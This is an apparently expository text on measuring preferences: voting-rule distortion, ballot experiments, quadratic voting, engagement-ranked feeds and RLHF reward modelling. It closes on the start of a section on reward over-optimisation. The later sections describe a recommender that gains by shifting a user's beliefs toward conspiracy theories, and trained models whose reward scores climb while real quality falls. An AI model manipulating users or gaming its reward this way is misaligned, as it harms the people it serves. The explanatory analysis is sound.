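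A rule with a good expected ratio can still occasionally produce a very bad result. If 99 voters live at A and one at B, a random ballot elects B 1% of the time, and the voters' average distance to B is 99 times their average distance to A. In *Concentration of Distortion*, Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020) reduce this risk by drawing several voters' favourites and letting the whole electorate choose between them. The chance of a very bad result falls exponentially with the number of favourites drawn.

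The two models give such different results because they make different assumptions about what a ranking implies. With unit-sum utilities, people who voted for the winner may have been almost indifferent while half the electorate loved something else. With distances, anyone who prefers the winner to another option must be some distance from that option, which limits how good it can be for the electorate as a whole. The ratios also measure different things. If the winner is 11 km away on average and the best option is 10 km away, the ratio is only 1.1, even if the extra kilometre matters a great deal.

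The choice of model can therefore reverse a recommendation. With unit-sum utilities, plurality voting's ratio grows as slowly with the number of options as any deterministic rule's can. With distances, its ratio is at least 2m − 1 for m options, or 19 for ten, while other rules guarantee a ratio of at most 3. Distances are a plausible model for candidates on a left-right scale, but less so for a list of unrelated projects, where we can infer little from a voter liking one project about their view of the others. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) takes a third approach and assumes that voters choose noisily, so their mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are.

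### What one more bit can do

The unit-sum bounds assume that voters submit rankings. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues instead ask which ballot gives the best guarantee for a given number of bits.

With 100 options, a plurality vote carries 6.6 bits and guarantees a ratio of 10,000. Suppose each voter also says, yes or no, whether her favourite is worth more than a tenth of her total utility. A yes gives the favourite 1 point and a no gives it 0.1, and the option with the most points wins.

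Each voter values her favourite at least as much as the best option, and gives it at least as many points as its utility to her, so the best option's total utility is at most the total number of points. The winner has at least a hundredth of those points, and its points overstate its utility by at most a factor of ten. The best option's utility is therefore at most 100 × 10 = 1,000 times the winner's, so the extra bit improves the guarantee tenfold. In general, the bound falls from m² to m^1.5.

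Mandal and colleagues also show that if voters report a rough value for every option, the ratio stays below a constant however many options there are. This takes on the order of m log log m bits per voter. A ranking takes more, on the order of m log m, but can't guarantee a ratio below about the square root of m, even if a lottery picks the winner. Many of a ranking's bits record the order of options that the voter may hardly care about.

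*Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, a later paper by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, settles how many bits a ratio of d requires when every voter gets the same question. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires m/d bits if the question is fixed in advance and m/d³ if it is chosen at random. Halving d therefore doubles the bits needed for a fixed question and multiplies them by eight for a random one, although the random question still needs fewer. These formulas show how the number of bits grows, but they can't be used to set the length of an actual ballot.

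Approval ballots can also carry information about intensity if the instructions tell voters to tick every option worth more than a stated amount. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benade, Nath and colleagues, compared four formats for letting residents allocate public money and found this one best in theory. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) extends this to ballots with t thresholds, which sort options into t + 1 groups. For committees of a fixed size and rules that use chance, the best ratio grows as m^(1/(t+1)), so adding a second threshold reduces the growth from the square root of m to the cube root.

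All these ballots require voters to know their utilities and report them honestly. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, considers this realistic for software agents with economic goals, but much less so for people choosing between politicians. He therefore studies short messages about voters' rankings, in a model where the distance between a voter and a candidate measures how poorly the candidate suits the voter. A rule can combine any two of a low ratio, short ballots and no use of chance, but it can't have all three if everyone votes once with a ballot of the same format.

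Voting in several rounds avoids this limit. Under Plurality Veto, each candidate starts with one point per first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have any, and the last candidate to lose all her points wins. This guarantees a ratio of 3 with two short messages per voter, but the voters must act one after another. In *Tree Plurality Veto*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026) group voters by their favourites and hold many small elections at the same time. The winners then compete in the next round. With r rounds, the ratio is at most 2r − 1. If 100 candidates have at least one first-choice vote each, three rounds guarantee a ratio of 5, and nobody has to rank more than ten candidates at a time.

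### Experiments beside the polling station

French researchers have tested how often the ballot format matters in practice by inviting people to fill in a second, experimental ballot after voting in a presidential election. A worst-case ratio doesn't measure this frequency.

During the 2007 French presidential election, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki asked voters at three polling stations in Orsay, near Paris, to grade all twelve candidates on a verbal scale from "excellent" to "reject". The researchers then ranked the candidates by their median grades. The centrist François Bayrou rose from third place in the official vote at those polling stations to first, and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen fell from fourth to last. The official vote counted only the people who chose Le Pen, while the grades also recorded how many rejected him.

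Antoinette Baujard and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,340 voters in 2012, using approval ballots and numerical grades. The official two-round system favoured candidates who aroused strong feelings, while the experimental ballots favoured those acceptable to a broad range of voters.

These experiments show that the ballot format can change the order of candidates even when the same people vote on the same day, but not who would have won in France under another system. The participants were volunteers in a few places, and their experimental votes had no consequences, so they had less reason to vote tactically. Parties would also campaign differently, and perhaps nominate different candidates, if the official rules changed.

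### Several issues, one vote

A vote for a party combines many issues into one answer. Suppose five voters care equally about taxes, schools and transport, and two parties disagree on all three. Ana agrees with the Red party on taxes and schools, Ben on taxes and transport, and Carla on schools and transport. The other two voters agree with the Blue party on everything. Ana, Ben and Carla vote Red, so Red wins by three votes to two, even though three of the five voters agree with Blue on each issue.

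Bundling may also affect policy. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states where voters elect the officials who regulate electricity prices with states where politicians appoint them. When politicians appoint the regulators, electricity is one of many issues in a general election, and few people base their vote on it. They found that states with elected regulators had policies more favourable to consumers. States that elect regulators may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

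Separate votes on each issue avoid the problem in the example, but they work badly when issues depend on each other, as when a resident wants a new tram line only if taxes rise to pay for it. Separate votes also let a majority with mild views outvote a minority with strong views on every issue.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people express intensity by casting more votes on the issues they care about most. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. A voter with 100 credits who cares three times as much about transport as about parks could cast nine votes on transport and three on parks, for 81 + 9 = 90 credits. Her last vote on transport costs 17 credits and her last vote on parks costs 5, so the ratio is close to three. If she thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on either issue, she does best to cast votes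 roughly in proportion to her utilities. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to spend all 100 credits on transport.

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version of quadratic voting to set priorities among spending bills. David Quarfoot and colleagues compared the method with ordinary rating scales in surveys, and reported in 2017 that ratings clustered at the extremes and in the middle, while quadratic votes were spread more like a bell curve. That difference doesn't by itself show that the votes are more accurate, because a limited budget forces people to hold back on some issues.

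A 2021 study by Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues offers better evidence, because it compared both formats with how people chose to donate money to causes. Quadratic votes matched the donations more closely than ratings on a five-point scale did. But donating also means dividing a limited budget, so this test may favour quadratic voting. Neither study shows that the quadratic rule itself matters, since any fixed budget would make people set priorities.

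Giving everyone the same number of credits assumes, as unit-sum normalisation does, that they all have the same total at stake. Selling votes for real money would avoid that assumption but favour the rich. The result also depends on which issues are on the agenda, because voters must divide the same credits among all of them.

Organised groups also have an advantage. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes on an issue, while ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits. A group that trades favours across issues, or one person who registers under several names, can therefore gain the same influence with fewer credits. Even a voter acting alone has reason to save her credits for close contests. If she cares most about a measure that is certain to pass, she should spend nothing on it, and she will then appear indifferent to it on her ballot.

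## Clicks, likes and watch time

Social networks and video sites record what people click, like and watch, and use those records to decide what to show them next. They rarely ask users what they want. A platform can collect thousands of these records about one person in a month, far more than any election or survey could, but she doesn't produce them to tell anyone what she prefers.

### From a log to a feed

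A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts in a feed. The platform logs which posts it showed to each user and what she did with them. Engineers train a model on this log to predict how likely she is to take each possible action on a new post. The post's score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of her feed. The system logs whatever she does with them, and engineers train the next version of the model on that log.

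PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its main feed in January 2026. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted user actions. According to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify, these include sharing the post, following its author and dwelling, which means spending time on the post. Blocking the author or reporting the post has a negative weight. The formula Twitter published in 2023 apparently didn't include dwelling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this omission was good, because people often can't help staring at posts they would never share.

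The weights matter as much as the predictions. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, citing internal documents, that in early 2018 Facebook counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction as 5 and a substantial comment as 30. Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. She has a 1% chance of liking a post by a politician she can't stand, a 4% chance of reacting with an angry emoji and a 4% chance of writing a substantial comment. That post scores 0.01 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.41, so it appears above the photo.

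Facebook can check the predictions against what Ana does next, but the log contains only actions, so Facebook can't use it to check whether a comment shows thirty times as much preference as a like, or any preference at all. The weights are based on the assumption that people want to see whatever they engage with. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe this as predicting clicks while hoping to identify preferences. Predicting clicks more accurately doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

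### How Facebook set its weights

Facebook introduced these weights after its users began to comment, like and reshare less in 2017. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would give priority to posts that start conversations. According to Metz, staff had little more than a month to choose the numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of interaction they found meaningful. They also used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. These experiments did not measure what those people's friends wanted to read.

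Facebook's ranking at first gave an angry reaction the same weight as a loving one. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although this would bring them more such posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions from 5 to 4 in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. The company cut the weight of all reactions again in 2020, to 1.5, and that September it reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

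Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. These findings come from internal documents, and the newspaper accounts don't say how Facebook measured the changes. But the findings suggest that the company could have dropped the signal earlier without losing engagement. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff chose between 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction after discussing with the communications team which number would be easier to defend in public.

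The weights also influenced what people posted. Several European political parties told Facebook that they had turned to negative messages because engagement with their positive and policy posts had fallen sharply. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The parties may have had other reasons for the change, but if their explanation is right, later logs recorded users' choices from a worse selection of posts.

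### When people watch more than they want

A platform that cared only about its users' happiness could still misread their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

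In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Suppose Ana's considered self gets 2 units of utility from each video while she is interested, and would get 1 unit from spending the same time elsewhere. After each video there is a 90% chance that she is still interested, so she stays interested for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 videos on average. Her average gain is therefore (2 − 1) × 10 = 10 units.

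Once she has had enough, every further video gives her nothing and costs her 1 unit of time. But each video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, which starts the next one before she considers whether to stop. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) videos too many. Writing v for the value of a video, W for the value of her time and q for the chance that she is still interested,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

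net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose the site picks videos that are harder and harder to stop watching, but no better.

| Chance that impulse starts the next video (p) | Videos watched | Ana's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

If p rises further, visiting the site leaves Ana worse off, so she stops using it. Engineers see viewing time double and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, viewing time is always longest when the user gains nothing from visiting.

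The site could also have reached 20 videos by showing Ana videos that held her interest for longer. With q = 0.95 and no impulsive viewing, she watches 20 videos and gains 20 units. The average session length in the log is the same in both cases, so the engineers can't tell from an experiment that measures only viewing time whether they have made her better off.

Videos that are hard to stop watching can also be better videos. If the value of each video rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, Ana's gain is largest when she watches about 12 videos and falls to zero at about 30. Increasing her viewing time therefore benefits her only up to about 12 videos, and the site can't tell from session lengths where that point is.

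The model counts only the considered self's preferences as Ana's real ones, which is a judgement like deciding that Ben really wants to get up when his alarm rings. It also assumes that Ana correctly predicts what a visit is worth to her. Someone who underestimates her impulses could keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results are consistent with visits having a net benefit close to zero, but they don't show that impulsive viewing is the reason.

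### Comparing the feed with what people say they want

Researchers need evidence from outside the engagement log to test whether engagement tracks preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected such evidence from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

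People liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility from one political side toward the other (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the extra time was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

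Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said she wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell without this side effect.

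The simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had selected. A platform could choose from many more, including polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey rather than scrolling past them.

Quick choices may be less reliable evidence of preference than slow ones. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 981 people to choose four films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned names to the strangers to signal their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name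 suggested someone of their own group. For those with 5 minutes, the difference was 3.1 points.

Agan and colleagues trained one recommender on the slow choices and another on the rushed ones. The first ranked films recommended by the user's own group about 1 place higher than the others, and the second ranked them 2.7 places higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The rankings showed the same pattern, with gaps of 1.9 places for slow choices and 3.3 for rushed ones, but the men's choices showed no significant bias at either speed, and the measured bias was slightly smaller when they were rushed. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages away much of the noise in individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But a model can also pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and a single pair of models isn't enough to rule that out.

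They also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated the posts in their feeds from 1 to 7. Among posts that people wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers studied religion instead of race, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People say they use this feature more deliberately than the News Feed.

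This comparison is only suggestive, because the two features differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked people how much they wanted to see each post, but for suggested friends they asked how familiar people were with each one, which isn't the same as wanting to add them. In the American audit, people showed no sign of favouring their own race in their stated preferences, while Milli's participants did favour their own political side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reduce one kind of bias and increase another.

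### People can only click what they see

Agan and colleagues also recorded which posts 104 of the American users had recently reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in the feed, and 60% of the ten users had most recently responded to. Posts by people of another race were less likely to appear near the top of the feed, and users were less likely to respond to those that did.

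An engineer who reads the logged 60% as a measure of taste will overestimate how much people prefer posts from their own group, because the figure partly reflects which posts the earlier ranking showed them. This is exposure bias, and collecting more clicks from the same ranking will not remove it.

Suppose a site has 1,000 users, half of whom are cooking fans. If everyone saw a new cooking video, 60% of the fans and 10% of the others would click on it, for an overall click rate of 35%. But the current ranking shows it to 90% of the fans and only 10% of the others. The log then contains 270 clicks from 450 fans and 5 clicks from 50 others. That is 275 clicks from 500 people, a click rate of 55%.

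Inverse exposure weighting corrects this by dividing each click by the probability that the user would see the video:

270/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 300 + 50 = 350 clicks from 1,000 users, or 35%

The correction makes the estimate more sensitive to luck, because each click from someone who isn't a fan now counts ten times. If 8 of them click instead of 5, the estimate rises to 38%. If the ranking shows the video to only 1% of them, about 5 people see it and each click counts a hundred times. There is a 59% chance that none of the five clicks, and the estimate is then about 30%. A single click raises it to 40%. In general, if a user sees the video with probability e and would click on it with probability c, her weighted click has a variance of c/e − c². The variance therefore grows about tenfold when exposure becomes ten times rarer.

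Engineers can limit the weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. If the ranking never shows cooking videos to some people, weighting cannot show whether they would have clicked. Engineers can get evidence about such hidden posts by showing everyone a few posts at random, though this makes the feed a little worse for users. Weighting also requires the platform to know how likely each person was to see each post, and it estimates only what people would click on, not whether they would be glad they had.

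### Changing the preference to suit the feed

Exposure can also change what people like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a recommender trained to maximise a user's total engagement over time can gain by causing such a change. The user, Bob, dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100.

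Suppose leaving Bob alone scores 0. Ten conspiracy posts score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. By his original preferences, the same ten posts are worth −1,000. If showing conspiracy theories leads to more engagement later, training for total engagement favours showing them, even if nobody intends this. Training a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings can have the same effect.

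A recommender that maximised only the score of the next post would not incur the initial loss. But Carroll and colleagues point out that optimising over a shorter period can create other incentives to influence people. Scoring every post by Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything.

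Their argument is theoretical, and it applies to real feeds only if feeds can change people. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in users' feelings about the opposing party. Milli and colleagues note that such an experiment can't detect effects that ranking has by changing what people post, because everyone else keeps posting as before.

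Later experiments on X did find effects. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people more or less content that expressed partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes changed their feelings towards the opposing party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X, which they published in 2026. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some political questions, while people who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. Turning a ranking off may therefore not reveal its earlier effects, which could help explain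 the null result at Facebook. Like Guess, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on feelings towards the opposing party.

These experiments suggest that feeds can change political attitudes, usually by small amounts. They didn't test whether the changes made people more engaged, which is what would reward a recommender system for causing them in Carroll's model.

### Asking users instead

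If clicks are unreliable, a platform can ask people whether they were glad to see a post and rank posts by their answers. Few users will answer questions about every post, so the platform has to generalise from a small sample. YouTube said in 2021 that it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them.

Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find which kinds of post get more clicks than people's answers justify, and then ranking those kinds lower in everyone's feed. A platform without survey answers could compare a quick action, such as pausing on a post, with a slower one, such as commenting. Posts that do well only on the quick action probably owe some of their success to impulse. Effort is an imperfect sign of preference, however. A comment takes more effort than a like, but the heavy weight Facebook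 gave to comments still seems to have favoured hostile posts.

Surveys also have a selection problem, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of users are on a site all day, and 70% of them want more political posts, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 38% of users want more. If 10% of the heavy users answer a survey but only 1% of the others do, a survey of 1,000 users will get 20 answers from heavy users and 8 from the rest. About 59% of the people who answer will want more political posts, and a model trained on their answers could give everyone a more political feed.

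Dividing each answer by the response rate of the person's group corrects the error, as it did for exposures, and again increases the variance. This doesn't help if annoyed users are more likely to answer than contented users who spend just as long on the site, because the platform can't calculate separate response rates without knowing who is annoyed. And people who have already quit, as Ana did when the videos became too hard to stop watching, never see the survey.

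## Training a reward model on human comparisons

In a comparison, a person says which of two texts is better, whereas a click only records what they did with a post. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody had written a reward function. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became the main way to turn language models into assistants. It fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score highly on it, so errors in the reward model can affect everything the language model writes.

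### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. At first it can only continue text in the style of its training data. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, developers begin by training it on a small set of good example answers. This gives them the reference policy, and RLHF then takes four steps:

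1. Developers collect prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the reference policy.
2. Annotators say which response in a pair they prefer.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
4. They train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, setting β to 1. If an annotator prefers response y₊ to y₋, the loss on that comparison is

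loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. When it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, and the gradient with respect to the scores is 2.7 times as large for the wrong prediction as for the right one.

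In the last step, developers look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses generated by the new policy π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This means that r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Rearranging gives the solution:

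π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/λ), and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the second has a reward 1 point higher.

| KL penalty (λ) | Relative boost to the second response | Its new probability |
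|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in the reward. If annotators choose one of two responses 52.5% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by only 0.1. With λ = 0.05 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the trained model produces the slightly preferred one 88% of the time.

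There are too many possible responses to calculate these probabilities directly, so developers use an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more likely in small steps.

### Skipping the reward model

PPO requires developers to run several large models at once. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward:

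r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward. Z(x) is impractical to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Substituting the rest into the loss gives

loss = −ln σ(λ ln(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − λ ln(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)))

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. With λ = 1, the policy implies that annotators choose the preferred response 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it implies only 53%, so the probabilities have to move much further to fit the same choices.

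With unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model, PPO and DPO have the same optimum. They can differ in practice because PPO uses scores for new responses as the model changes, while standard DPO uses only the pairs already collected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared them on nine tests, mostly of skills such as mathematics. The starting model averaged 54.1 and its DPO version 60.3. PPO did about as well as DPO with any reasonably good reward model derived from the same starting model, and the best PPO run did slightly better.

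### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect training, because Z(x) cancels it. But scores for different prompts lack a common scale, as the comparisons of Chinese paintings did before researchers added ratings.

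The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt depends on how consistently annotators choose one over the other, not on how much the difference matters to them. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer a correctly spelled response to one with a spelling mistake. On a medical question, only 60% prefer the response with the correct dose to one with the wrong dose, because many don't notice the error. The fitted gaps are ln(99/1) = 4.6 and ln(60/40) = 0.41, so the spelling mistake counts about eleven times as much as the wrong dose.

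According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each set of answers to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. A 99% majority and a 60% majority then produce identical labels, so the data no longer contain even rough evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to the other. If all the labels for a pair agree, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap depends on technical choices such as when training stops.

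Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the example of three responses in a cycle, each winning two-thirds of its comparisons with the next. To fit these results, each response would have to score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the next, but the three differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

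### Outcomes or decisions

Some systems learn from comparisons of short clips of behaviour instead of complete answers. The usual model adds up the reward within each clip and assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Bradley Knox and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every minute on the road. In one two-minute clip she drives towards her destination, and in another she drives away from it. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge decisions by regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because she has wasted two minutes and needs another two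 to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. In the researchers' experiments, this model fitted people's choices better than the usual one.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but developers fit the usual model. The fitted numbers then approximate each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. For example, if every minute of a trip has a true reward of −1, a minute towards the destination scores 0 and a minute away from it scores −2.

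An advantage is the true reward with potential shaping added, where Φ is the value of the best possible future from each situation. A driver who follows the fitted numbers will therefore still take the best route, as long as the roads stay the same. If a bridge closes, the best futures change and following the old numbers can lead to the wrong route, while the true penalty of 1 point per minute would still be correct.

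The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same situation, continue to the end and involve no chance. Comparisons of two complete answers to one prompt broadly meet these conditions. The difference between the models matters more when annotators compare parts of an unfinished conversation or a few steps of an AI agent's work.

### How well raters and reward models agree

Raters often disagree about which response is better. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

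*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia care. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.78 on an easier set of pairs.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any model can predict a single rater's choice. Suppose a share q of raters prefers the more popular response in every pair. Two random raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a model that always picks the popular response is right with probability q. Agreement of 73% therefore limits accuracy to about 84%, and agreement of 56% limits it to about 67%. If some pairs are more contentious than others, the same agreement rate implies a lower limit. Predicting the majority vote of several raters is easier, because the vote averages out some of their differences.

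Many benchmarks avoid disagreement by using questions with right and wrong answers. RewardBench 2 gives a reward model 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that an experimental version reached 86.5%.

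Reward models are less accurate at predicting people's votes. Liu and colleagues report that their main model correctly predicted 77.3% of real users' choices between two responses, and the experimental version 79.8%. Earlier open reward models scored between 59% and 64%. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model predicted which response people preferred in 57–71% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one in 72–88%. Both did best on mathematics, where raters can often check which answer is right. These tests left out ties, which makes prediction easier.

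*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. None exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject, so a model that predicts popular choices well may still predict many individuals' preferences poorly.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good results in training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the selected responses. But when they trained language models with PPO, reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with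 worse results after training.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses collected in advance. Training a language model against the reward model instead searches for responses with unusually high scores, some of which the reward model overrates. Quality and score usually rise together at first, but with stronger optimisation the score can keep rising while quality falls. This is called over-optimisation.

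Random errors in the scores don't necessarily make quality fall as scores rise. If the errors and the real differences in quality are equally large, independent and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. Quality falls when the features that inflate the highest scores also make the responses worse, as when answers are padded with impressive but irrelevant detail.

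Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell, along curves that depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

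picking the best of N responses: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

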